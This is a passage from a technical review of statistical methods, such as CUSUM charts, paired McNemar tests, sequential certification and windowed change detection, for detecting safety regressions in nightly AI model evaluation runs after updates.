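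Quesenberry's figure is for charts that judge each result separately. CUSUM charts are more sensitive to an error in the baseline because they are designed to detect small persistent differences, and a wrong baseline produces one. Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon (2004), in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters*, worked out how to approximate the distribution of the time to an alarm when the baseline and σ are estimates. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, cite that paper and a 2006 review by Jensen and colleagues for the view that a plug-in chart, which treats the estimates as the true values, needs "inordinately large and unproductive" samples. They put the number needed at "many hundreds of readings".

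More recent work has raised the requirement. Saleh, Zwetsloot and colleagues (2016), in *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters*, concluded that adequately reducing the spread of run lengths between users would take impractically large samples. Diko and colleagues (2019), in *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean*, focused on users with unluckily short run lengths and concluded that even larger samples were needed. Gandy and Kvaløy found a substantial effect with 1,000 past observations, which fits the table above, where a 1,000-run history with an ordinary error still makes the run length almost a fifth shorter than intended.

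*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports a milder result for short production runs, which resemble the life of a model version better than a factory line that runs for years. The study simulated 200 histories of each length, designed a chart from each history and computed the chart's actual performance. With 25 groups of five measurements, the average run length fell between about 24 and 31 against a target of 30. The paper still recommends at least 100 groups to anyone who needs a firm guarantee. The narrow spread is probably due in large part to the use of a truncated run length, which stops counting when the production run ends. That limit on the spread does not apply to a nightly monitor with a target of a year or more.

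In all these recommendations, one observation is one run of the safety suite, not one prompt. A nightly run of 475 prompts gives one observation, so collecting 300 takes about ten months.

### Fitting the threshold to the history

Few pipelines can collect that much, and the usual remedy in the literature is to raise the threshold to allow for error in the baseline. Most of this work now uses a criterion proposed by Willem Albers and Wilbert Kallenberg. The evaluator picks a minimum average run length and a probability, say 90%, then sets the threshold so that the chart built from this history has that probability of meeting the minimum. Does and colleagues strongly encourage practitioners to design charts this way.

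Gandy and Kvaløy obtain the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that treats the observed history as the true distribution and generates artificial histories from it. For each artificial history, the program estimates a baseline and σ and computes a threshold from them. It then computes the threshold that a chart with those estimates would actually need, which is possible because the distribution behind the artificial data is known. The evaluator repeats this many times to see how far the first threshold can fall short of the second, then adds a margin large enough to cover 90% of the gaps.

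In their simulations with 50 past observations and a target run length of 100, the unadjusted chart had a run length below 50 more than 20% of the time. The adjusted chart reached 100 in about 90% of cases, as intended, and took only slightly longer to detect a real shift. On strongly skewed data, a bootstrap that drew artificial data from a fitted normal curve missed its target, but one that resampled the actual observations did well, particularly with 500 of them. A suite on which the model almost never fails will produce skewed nightly rates, so resampling is the safer choice there.

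Saleh and colleagues and Diko and colleagues also report that the adjustment weakens detection only slightly, but the loss is larger for very short histories. The next table uses Siegmund's formula to calculate the thresholds that give the running example a 90% chance of having an average run length of at least 338. The calculation treats σ as known, so the true thresholds would be somewhat higher.

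| History (*m* runs) | Threshold *h* | Detection delay if the baseline happens to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

With 100 old runs, the guarantee adds about two nights to the delay of 8.3 nights. With ten, it adds 13, so the evaluator would wait three weeks to detect a regression, but only ten post-update runs are available. The adjustment therefore makes a short history safe to use but slows detection. This added delay is a better argument for long histories than the fixed-split table, where most of the benefit came from the first 40 runs.

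### When one model version has only a few weeks of runs

But evaluators seldom have hundreds of comparable runs of one model version. A history of 300 nightly runs requires ten months in which nobody changes the weights, system prompt, safeguards, judge or prompt set. A version that lasts six weeks provides only about 40. The evaluator can go further back only by including older versions, and if those had a different violation rate, they bias the baseline in a way that averaging more of their runs won't remove. A later section covers how often that happens.

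The objection is sound, but it applies far more to the plug-in chart than to the fixed comparison. With 40 old runs, the fixed comparison at the update date has 81% power, against a maximum of about 88%. With the same 40 runs, the chart needs a threshold of 5.9 and takes 12 nights.

Control-chart researchers address short histories with the self-starting chart, which can begin with as few as three runs. It compares each new result with the mean and standard deviation of all the results before it. Because a comparison with three runs is much less certain than one with 50, the chart uses Student's t distribution to convert each deviation into a standard normal score. It then feeds these scores into Page's formula. If the nightly results are independent and normally distributed, the scores are too, and the average run length on an unchanged model exactly equals the textbook value for a known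 baseline.

Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that this holds only on average, since an evaluator whose first few runs are unusual will have an unusual chart. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the objection misreads the method, which requires fresh warm-up runs after every alarm, so an unusual start affects monitoring only until the next alarm. They add that the same objection would apply to the ordinary two-sample t-test, whose 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the old samples one might have drawn.

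Their mathematics is right, but a safety pipeline will often break the condition. After a false alarm, an evaluator would naturally keep the old baseline, and one baseline may serve several charts at once. Gandy and Kvaløy give these two reasons for judging a chart by the history it actually uses. The fixed comparison has the same weakness if an evaluator tests successive updates against the same ten old runs. When those runs average two standard errors too low, each test has a 22% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

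A self-starting chart also can't supply the information that a short history lacks. As with recursive residuals, regressed runs enter the comparison mean and pull it up. With ten old runs, post-update runs make up half of the mean by the eleventh new night. The remaining deviation is then about 0.5, which the allowance cancels. Over the first ten nights, the regression adds about 1.9 units to the score, far short of a threshold of 4. With 100 old runs it adds about 4.5 units, and with a fixed, correct baseline it adds 5. (These sums ignore resets and the estimation of σ.) For this reason, Does and colleagues advise caution about updating the baseline during monitoring. They describe a scheme by Capizzi and Masarotto that delays each baseline update, so that results from a regressed system are less likely to enter the baseline before the alarm.

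An evaluator can also make each run larger. If the nightly suite grows from 475 prompts to 1,900, σ halves and the same one-point regression becomes a shift of two standard deviations. The evaluator can then set the allowance at 1 and lower the threshold to about 2.1, which keeps the average run length at 338. With ten old runs and a baseline one standard error too high, the delay is about four nights instead of 15. A baseline that is too low still reduces the average run length to about 87, but that is better than 56. Does and colleagues also expect estimation error to matter less in charts designed for larger shifts, though they say the question needs more study.

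## The case for testing at the update date instead of searching for it

The fixed comparison in the previous section reached 81% power with 40 old runs and ten new ones because it tested a single split. Holders of this position say that a developer should always test that way. The deployment log records when the update shipped, so a search over possible dates uses up power to find something the developer already knows. (The figures for the running example are again worked arithmetic.)

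### The price of searching

The two-sided 5% threshold is 1.96 for a single date chosen in advance. For a search that keeps the largest result from the middle 70% of the series, the threshold is 2.95, the square root of the 8.68 that *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives for the squared statistic. The note corrects a 1993 table in which the thresholds for models with eight parameters were too low, so that a nominal 5% test raised false alarms 8.4% of the time. The error did not affect the one-parameter case, which applies here because a violation rate's only parameter is its mean.

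With 40 old runs and ten new ones, raising the threshold to 2.95 cuts the chance of crossing it at the true split from 81% to 45%. Reaching 80% takes ten post-update runs with the fixed comparison and about 23 with the search. Neighbouring splits add a little to the search's power, so the real gap is slightly smaller. If the date is known, the developer can also test only for a rise, which lowers the threshold to 1.64 and raises the power to 88%.

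Narrowing the search recovers only part of the loss. In Andrews's table, a search over the middle 20% of the series still needs a threshold of 2.53, compared with 3.12 for the middle 90%. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* adds that two analysts with the same data can reach contradictory conclusions because they trimmed the ends differently. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics package, averaging the test statistic over all the candidate dates instead of taking its maximum is optimal for small changes, but no search can have more power than the best test for the right date.

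A developer may have several dates to check, because system prompts, safeguards and judges can change at different times. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the dates keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. With five dates, the threshold for each is 2.58, and it stays below the search threshold of 2.95 for up to 15 dates.

The dates have to come from the update log. An analyst who picks the night where the rate seems to jump on a plot is searching for the date, so a threshold of 1.96 is too low. In a long series without any change, the largest test statistic in the middle 70% of the series exceeds 1.96 about 40% of the time.

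### Letting the history set the threshold

The fixed comparison still needs a value for σ and assumes that nights are independent. Gregory Chow's 1960 test, the classic test for a change at a known date, has a similar weakness. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, points out that when few observations follow the change, Chow's test is valid only under restrictive conditions, including independent and normally distributed errors, even if the series is long. His alternative works with as little as one observation after the change and uses the earlier data to set its threshold.

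Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016) set out the method's steps in *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, which adapts it to detect share-price bubbles that are still growing. The analyst computes the same statistic from the *r* newest runs and from every stretch of *r* consecutive runs in the history (runs 1 to *r*, runs 2 to *r* + 1, and so on). A history of *m* runs contains *m* − *r* + 1 such stretches. The test raises an alarm if the newest value exceeds 95% of the old ones.

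In the running example, the statistic can be the ten-night average. A history of 100 runs contains 91 stretches of ten, and the newest average has to exceed all but the four highest. With independent noise, that threshold would usually be near 5.5%. If neighbouring nights have similar results, ten-night averages vary more, but this is also true in the history, so the threshold rises to match. The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate the long-run variance, and estimating it can make a large regression undetectable. A short incident long ago also has little effect on the test, because it affects only a few of the stretches.

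The method needs a long history, though. Forty old runs give 31 stretches of ten, but no more than four that don't overlap. With fewer than 29 old runs, there are fewer than 20 stretches, so the top 5% is less than one stretch. In simulated series of 100 and 200 observations, Astill and colleagues found slightly too many false alarms with the shorter series. The excess grew with the length of the stretch and generally shrank with more history.

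Nor does a known date guarantee detection, since this is the test that found no break after the Lehman bankruptcy in the bank-share data.

### Comparing the same prompts before and after

All the tests so far reduce a run to one number. If the evaluator uses the same prompts before and after the update, the individual results contain more information than the two totals.

Suppose the evaluator runs 475 prompts once on each version. The old version gives 24 unsafe responses and the new one gives 34. An unpaired test, which treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.17. But 20 of the prompts got unsafe responses from both versions, 14 only from the new one and 4 only from the old one. If the update made no difference on balance, each of the 18 prompts whose result changed was equally likely to change in either direction. Eighteen coin tosses come out at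 least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time, so the exact paired p-value is about 0.03.

The rise is ten prompts in either case. The unpaired test compares it with a standard deviation of 7.4 prompts, which includes variation from one set being harder than the other by chance. Using identical prompts removes that variation and lowers the standard deviation to √18, or about 4.2.

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar introduced this kind of test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it to language models and derived its approximate power. Write *N* for the number of prompts, Δ for the rise in the violation rate and *f* for the share of prompts that flip. The signal is

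$$\Delta \sqrt{\frac{N}{f}}$$

and a one-sided test at the 5% level compares it with 1.64. If 3.8% of prompts flip, as they do here, a one-point rise takes about 2,340 prompts to detect with 80% power. An unpaired comparison of one run with another needs about 6,420 prompts per version.

Pairing helps less when more prompts flip between passing and failing. If retraining raised the failure rate from 5% to 6%, and which prompts failed afterward was unrelated to which failed before, about 10.4% of prompts would flip and pairing would have no advantage.

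Running the same 475 prompts on ten nights doesn't produce 4,750 independent pairs. Kübler and colleagues warn that p-values become unreliable if an analyst counts reruns of one question as independent observations. They recommend a permutation test that accepts scores between zero and one. The evaluator can average each prompt's results over the nights, then randomly swap each prompt's before and after averages many times to see how large a difference chance produces.

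Pairing also removes the need for stored results if the developer keeps the old version available, because an evaluator can then run both versions on the same night with the same judge.

### How small a change paired tests can find

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether cheaper ways of serving a model make it less accurate. Most of these methods store the model's numbers with fewer bits. They compared each cheaper variant with the original on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the largest model. The table shows some of the results. The first five rows are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the last is for one with 70 billion.

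| Variant | Newly wrong | Newly right | Share that flipped | Drop in accuracy (points) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Same model, other hardware | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights only | 577 | 549 | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
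| 8-bit cache and attention, 70 billion | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The first two rows are null tests, which compare a model with itself, and a later section discusses them. Almost the same share of answers changed in the fourth and fifth rows, but only the changes in the fifth were mostly for the worse, so an evaluator shouldn't judge an update by the number of flips.

The paper bases its claim that the method can detect a drop of 0.3% on the last row. Pairing clearly matters there, since an unpaired test on the same totals gives a p-value of about 0.28. But the evidence for this drop is weaker than the claim suggests. Kübler and colleagues compute three p-values for every variant and report a degradation if any is below 5%. This rule could in principle produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate was lower in their simulations. Requiring one of the three to be below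 1.7% would cap the rate at about 5%, but this drop would not meet that threshold, because its smallest p-value is 2.5%.

The three p-values come from different ways of combining benchmarks, and testing a safety suite with several categories involves the same choice. The pooled test, shown in the table, counts all the questions together. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of decline and corrects for having picked it. Fisher's method combines each benchmark's p-value. In simulations, pooling worked best when every benchmark declined slightly and max drop worked best when only one did, with Fisher's method in between.

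Pooling can miss a regression in one set of questions. In the variant with 8-bit weights, 17 answers to a set of science questions became wrong and 4 became right. The pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two p-values were both about 0.013. Pooling a safety suite's results could hide a regression in, say, biology prompts in the same way.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money and add no signal. They ran the smaller Llama model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping these kept 86% and 89% of the flips in two later comparisons. This filter would suit a safety suite poorly, because it would remove the many prompts that the model refuses every time, and the evaluator needs those prompts to detect a refusal that suddenly fails.

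### How many answers change in a real version update

A new model version changes far more answers than storing the same model with fewer bits. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of successive models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question ten times. To decide whether a model's success rate on a question had really changed, he used the reliable change index, which therapists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. The index divides the change in success rate by the standard error of that change, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable.

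From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably deteriorated. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% improving and 12.7% deteriorating. The losses were in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen. Average accuracy over the whole suite can therefore rise while accuracy in one subject falls.

Cacioli compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions that appeared to change had not reliably done so. These errors matter to anyone who inspects individual prompts, but they affect a paired test of the total less because random flips in both directions tend to cancel.

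To check the results against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reported that the 254 Qwen deteriorations stayed within the range that shuffling produced. The upper limit of that range, 299, is about what coin tosses would give for 560 changed questions, so the shuffling apparently tested whether one direction dominated, not whether the individual changes were real. The Llama counts are also inconsistent, because the percentages above correspond to 426 changed questions but the chance calibration lists 591 (321 improvements and 270 deteriorations). The finding of large movements in both directions probably still holds, though the exact Llama figures may be wrong.

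The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions tested knowledge, not refusals. Still, when a fifth or more of the answers change, *f* is large, and an evaluator needs correspondingly more prompts to detect a small net rise.

### Certifying that an update does no harm

A test that finds no regression doesn't show that there is none. Suppose nine of the 475 prompts newly failed and nine newly passed. The estimated change is zero, but the approximate one-sided 95% upper bound is a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the failure rate, which is larger than the regression in the running example.

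*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes DISCERN, a procedure that requires evidence that an update is acceptable. The developer chooses a tolerance, say one percentage point, and runs the old and new models on the same inputs. Testing continues until the procedure can either certify that the error rate has risen by less than the tolerance or raise an alarm because the rate has risen at all.

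Inputs on which both models give the same answer don't affect the difference in their error rates. If the models disagree on 0.5% of inputs, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.5 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. DISCERN therefore begins by counting disagreements, which requires no labels. It certifies the update once the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate falls below the tolerance. If the models disagree too often to certify the update this way, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN uses those labels to estimate the difference in error rates. The confidence limits hold simultaneously at all times, so the developer can check after each input without raising the false-alarm rate.

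In theory, the number of labels needed is proportional to ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε is the tolerance. If inputs are labelled without regard to disagreement, the number is proportional to ρ/ε². Ignoring constants, that would be 20 times as many labels at a disagreement rate of 5%.

Balachandran tested the procedure on 715 pairs of classifiers for text, documents and images, and on 70 pairs of small language models fine-tuned to classify text. For each pair he knew the true change in the error rate. The results of the main classifier experiment were as follows:

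- The 95% confidence limits excluded the true value in 1 of 4,290 simulated audits.
- Of 660 audits with a regression of at least two points, 651 raised an alarm within 5,000 inputs, after a median of 964.
- None of the 2,406 audits of harmless updates raised a false alarm.
- At a tolerance of one point, 56% of the 1,672 audits that could end in a certificate needed no labels.
- Where disagreement exceeded 1%, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input.

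On the language models, the procedure detected about 92% of the larger regressions, again without a false alarm. The limits failed far less often than the permitted 5%, so they are evidently conservative, and the procedure needs extra inputs as a result.

DISCERN also covers long sequences of updates. A developer who tests 12 harmless updates at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. To limit this risk, Balachandran divides a single error budget among all future updates, giving the *k*th update a share proportional to 1/*k*². With a total budget of 5%, the first update gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow. The amount of testing each audit needs grows only logarithmically as its share shrinks.

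However, this guarantee covers each verdict separately. Ten updates that each raise the error rate by 0.9 points could all pass at a tolerance of one point, and the last version would be nine points worse than the first. A developer can guard against this by also comparing every new version with one fixed reference version.

The larger obstacle for safety suites is that the theory excludes open-ended text scored by a judge. Two refusals rarely have identical wording, so two chat models would count as disagreeing on nearly every prompt. An evaluator could compare the judge's verdicts instead of the texts, but even when the judge calls both responses safe, either one may be unsafe, so the zero-label certificate no longer follows. The evaluator can still use a paired sequential test if they accept the judge's verdict as the measure.

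Even this method needs a window if the inputs drift. In two artificial drift scenarios, the ordinary confidence limits missed the target value as it moved in 6.4% and 15.9% of audits. Restarting them every 2,000 inputs brought the failure rate per window to 0.01% and 6.5%. The remaining excess failures came from bursts of drift shorter than the window.

### When nobody knows the date

One objection to testing at the update date is that an outside evaluator who uses a provider's interface may not know that an update has happened, and a test at a known date can't find a change at an unknown one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a system that routes 93% of customer-support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider silently changes the underlying model. The paper documents no actual case of this, and a later section covers how often providers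 make unannounced changes. One reply to the objection is to test at known update dates and also monitor for changes at other times. The paper describes an existing tool, agentrial, that does both, using an exact test to compare versions and a CUSUM to watch for drift.

With a gradual rollout, even the developer has no single update date to test at. Suppose the share of requests that go to the new version rises by ten percentage points a night and reaches 100% on the tenth. The average shift over those ten nights is then 55% of its final size, and with 40 old runs the test's power drops from 81% to 34%. A developer can avoid this by sending the test prompts directly to each version, since only customers' traffic needs to go through the rollout.

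Where that isn't possible, the direction of the error matters. If the logged date is three nights too late, three regressed runs are counted among the 40 old ones, and power falls only to 74%. If it is three nights too early, three of the ten runs counted as new come from the old version, and power falls to 51%. Leaving out those three nights and testing the other seven raises power to 69%, so it's better to discard doubtful nights than to count them as new.

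Paired testing is also expensive for agents that carry out long tasks. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a trial, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, reduced the number of trials by 78% in the paper's experiments. At those prices, stored results from the old version are valuable even to someone who knows the exact update date.

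Some future systems may have no update date. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. If users who push back against refusals usually turn out to have legitimate reasons, the assistant could gradually learn to refuse less, with no single date on which it changed. The essay adds that continual learning like this has not arrived at scale for frontier models and may be some way off. It proposes, among other remedies, limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested and re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. An evaluator could check for drift by running the same prompts on the current model and a stored copy of the tested version. This requires no update date, but someone has to decide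 how often to repeat the comparison.

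## The case for monitoring without a fixed window

A comparison at the update date needs a date, and a windowed test needs a length. Supporters of the fourth position would rather supply neither. They want a rule that runs after every execution of the suite and finds the relevant stretch of results by itself. Page's chart does this if the evaluator knows the baseline. Most later methods try to do the same with an unknown baseline, an unknown shift size, or both. (The figures for the running example are worked arithmetic, and those for Page's chart use Siegmund's approximation.)

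### Why old good runs don't slow Page's chart

The reset at zero keeps old good runs from delaying detection. For a threshold of 4, the average delay is at most 8.3 nights, however many good nights came before the update. Without the reset, 1,000 good nights before the update would leave the running example's score near −500, and it would take about 1,000 more nights to get back to zero.

The reset also amounts to a search over windows. The score on night *t* equals

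$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; \max_{0 \le j < t} \sum_{i=j+1}^{t} (z_i - k)\right)$$

The chart in effect computes a total for the newest run, the newest two, the newest three and so on, and keeps the largest. It stores only one number.

No rule does better than Page's chart under a strict criterion that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971. The criterion is the average delay in detecting a change, given the worst possible date for the change and the worst possible results before it. Lorden proved that Page's chart minimises this delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it does so exactly, among all rules with at least the same average run length. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) and *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2022) both set out this result.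 It requires that runs are independent and that their distribution is fully known both before and after the change.

The same theory shows how much reducing false alarms delays detection. If each run adds its log-likelihood ratio to the score (the logarithm of how many times more probable the result is after the regression than before it), a threshold of log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The delay is then close to log γ / *I*, where *I* is the average log-likelihood ratio of a run after the change. For normally distributed results, *I* = δ²/2. With δ = 1, doubling the average run length increases the delay by about 1.4 nights, and multiplying it by ten increases the delay by about 4.6. With δ = 0.5, doubling it increases the delay by about 5.5 nights.

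The guaranteed threshold is stricter than necessary. For an average run length of 338 it is 5.8, but by Siegmund's formula 4 is enough. Using 5.8 instead of 4 raises the delay from 8.3 nights to 12.

### When the evaluator doesn't know the size of the regression

An evaluator has to pick the allowance before seeing the regression. The next table shows how much a wrong guess slows detection when the baseline is right and the average run length is 338.

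| True shift (δ) | Delay with an allowance of 0.5 | Delay with the best allowance for that shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 23 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

A chart designed for δ = 1 takes about a third longer than the ideal chart to detect a shift of δ = 0.3, and less than half a night longer at δ = 2. Methods that estimate the shift can therefore improve on it only modestly in this range.

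Xie and colleagues propose one such method, the window-limited CUSUM, which still needs the baseline. Before each new run, the evaluator estimates the shift by averaging the standardised deviations of the last *w* runs, or uses a preset minimum if that average is smaller. The new run then adds θ*z* − θ²/2 to the score, where θ is the estimate and *z* is the new run's deviation, and the score resets at zero as usual. If the last few nights averaged 1.2 and tonight's deviation is 0.9, the score goes up by 1.08 − 0.72 = 0.36. Because the estimate never includes the new run, a threshold of log γ still guarantees the average run length, even if the estimate is poor.

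A poor estimate slows detection. Estimation error reduces the average rise per run from δ²/2 to about δ²/2 − 1/(2*w*), so the score rises on average only if the window holds more than about 1/δ² runs. That threshold is one run for δ = 1 and 11 for δ = 0.3. A window that is too long also slows detection, because the method waits for it to fill. Xie and colleagues prove that the ratio of the method's delay to that of Page's chart approaches 1 if *w* grows with the average run length, γ, but more slowly than log γ. Their best window is √(2 log γ)/δ². For γ = 338, that is three or four runs at δ = 1 and about 38 at δ = 0.3.

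This formula depends on the unknown shift, so the paper also describes a parallel version, which runs every window from 1 to *W* and raises an alarm as soon as any score crosses the threshold. To keep the guarantee, the threshold rises to log(*W*γ). With *W* = 15, this could lengthen the delay by up to about five nights at δ = 1. In the paper's comparison at equal simulated average run lengths, however, the parallel version performed almost as well as the best single window.

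An older alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio test, re-estimates the shift for every possible starting date. For the newest ℓ runs, the best-fitting shift is their average deviation, and the evidence for a change is the square of their summed deviations, divided by 2ℓ. The test keeps the largest value over all ℓ. Many versions consider only recent starting dates to save computing time. Their window must be at least as long as the detection delay of Page's chart, which is log γ / *I*. That is 12 nights for δ = 1 and about 130 for δ = 0.3.

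Simulations by Xie and colleagues show how a short window can delay detection. For a shift of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio test detected the change sooner than the window-limited CUSUM with a window of 30, but became much slower with a window of 10. For a shift of 0.3, the window-limited CUSUM was faster even when the likelihood ratio test had a suitably long window. A monitor that can look back only ten nights is therefore poorly suited to detecting small regressions. The window-limited CUSUM avoids this problem because it uses its window only to estimate the shift, while its score retains evidence from before the window.

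FOCuS, a more recent algorithm, runs the likelihood ratio search over all starting dates without a window. It discards dates that can no longer produce the maximum, so it needs far less computation than a direct search. It gives the same result as running a moving window of every length, or a Page's chart for every shift size. The usual version assumes the evaluator knows the baseline, while another compares each stretch of new runs with all earlier runs. As with any search, the threshold has to be higher than for a single chart.

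The main argument for both FOCuS and the window-limited CUSUM is that they need less computation, but this hardly matters for a nightly suite. Even a direct search over 1,000 starting dates takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. The difference would matter to a developer who monitors every request in live traffic.

After an alarm, the evaluator will also want to know which part of the suite shows the regression. In a suite with biology and cybersecurity categories, it could be either or both. Warner and Fellouris point out that several established methods use results from before the change to identify the affected category. The longer the good period before the change, the more likely these methods are to identify the wrong one, even though the same old results can be harmless for detection. A fixed window reduces this error, but it has to be long enough to detect a small change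 and short enough to exclude old results, and there is no general rule for choosing its length. Warner and Fellouris instead restart each comparison at an estimated date of the change.

### When the baseline comes from a training sample

In a 1996 paper, Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White took a different approach to the unknown baseline. The evaluator first collects a training sample of *m* runs while the model is stable. After every later run, the monitor compares the runs since the training sample with that sample's mean and raises an alarm if the difference crosses a boundary. The boundary allows for the error in the training mean and, unlike Page's chart, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%.

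The simplest monitor adds up all the deviations from the training mean since monitoring began. With a two-sided 5% level and 100 training runs, the boundary for this sum starts at 22.4 standard deviations and rises by 0.224 a night, because the sum includes more noise every night. A regression with δ = 1 adds an average of one standard deviation a night. If it begins on the first night of monitoring, the sum reaches the boundary after about 29 nights. If it begins after 300 good nights, the sum takes about 116 more nights to reach the boundary, and after 1,000 good nights it takes about 318. Detection takes longer because the good nights raise the boundary but add nothing to the sum on average.

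Dette and Gösmann (2018), in *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection*, describe the same weakness. When a change comes late, the mean of all monitored runs still includes many from before it. One remedy, by Stefan Fremdt, compares the training mean with only the newest runs and tries every possible starting date. Dette and Gösmann object that this can still lose power if the training sample is small and the change late, because the comparison leaves out the good runs collected during monitoring. Their own method splits all the runs, including the training sample, at each candidate date and compares the two groups, so the baseline becomes more precise as good runs accumulate. Their monitoring period has a fixed maximum length, which the evaluator chooses as a multiple of *m*.

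Picking the right runs is only half the solution, though. The commonly used boundaries keep rising with the total length of the series, even when the monitor compares only a short recent stretch. Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, designed a monitor to correct this. TWIN stands for "two-window inspection", and after each run it works as follows:

1. Take the newest ℓ runs, for every ℓ up to half the length of the series. The newest runs can't include any from the training sample.
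2. If ℓ is smaller than the training sample, compare their sum with ℓ times the training mean. Otherwise, compare it with the sum of the first ℓ runs in the series.
3. Divide the difference by √ℓ, which is how the noise in ℓ runs grows, and by a term that rises very slowly with the number of comparisons.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest result over all ℓ, divided by the estimate of σ, exceeds the critical value.

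The penalty for noise depends mainly on the length of the recent stretch and hardly at all on how many good runs came earlier. The delay in detecting a shift of fixed size grows only with the logarithm of the series length, whereas with the older training-sample methods it grows in proportion to the waiting time once monitoring has gone on longer than training.

In simulations with 100 training runs and a shift of half a standard deviation after another 1,600, TWIN had detected the change in every series by the time monitoring ended 400 runs later. Five older methods, including Fremdt's and Dette and Gösmann's, raised an alarm in at most 8% of series, barely above the 5% expected without any change. When neighbouring runs were correlated, TWIN still raised an alarm in 95.4% of series and the older methods in at most 5.6%.

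The basic TWIN is unsafe when extreme results are common. With independent noise from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it raised false alarms in 92% to almost 100% of series, depending on the length of training. Extreme values should normally be much rarer in a nightly rate based on 475 prompts, but a judge that fails for one night could produce one. Bastian and Kutta also offer an adaptive version, which measures a window by its share of the squared deviations instead of its number of runs. An extreme night then counts as a long stretch, so the test divides its result by a larger number. This version raised false alarms in 1.5% to 2.7% of the same series.

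ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of past results that grows with each new one. Each time, it tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages in any split differ by more than chance would allow, it drops the older part. The window is therefore long while the rate is stable and short after a change.

ADWIN suits a series whose level often changes for legitimate reasons, but it has two drawbacks in a safety pipeline. First, once it has dropped the good runs, the regressed rate becomes the new baseline, so an evaluator has to treat each cut as an alarm and keep the old average on file. Second, its threshold is large, because its guarantee rests on bounds that hold for any outcomes between 0 and 1, and such bounds are loose when violations are rare. For a cut between 40 old nights and ten new ones, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard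 bound of this kind, requires the averages to differ by 2.2 percentage points at the 5% level, while the normal approximation requires 0.7. The regression in the running example is one point, so only the second threshold would usually detect it. Thresholds that use the observed variance narrow this gap.

### Guarantees that hold at any stopping time

Newer methods based on e-values avoid both normality assumptions and limits that hold only for long training samples. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, an e-value therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

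In the running example, the null hypothesis could be that the violation rate is at most 5%. The evaluator starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 for every unsafe response and by 0.9895 for every safe one. At a rate of exactly 5%, the factor averages 1. At 6%, the product grows by about 60% a night and passes 20 after six or seven nights. The evaluator can check the product after every prompt and stop at any time, and the false-alarm limit still holds.

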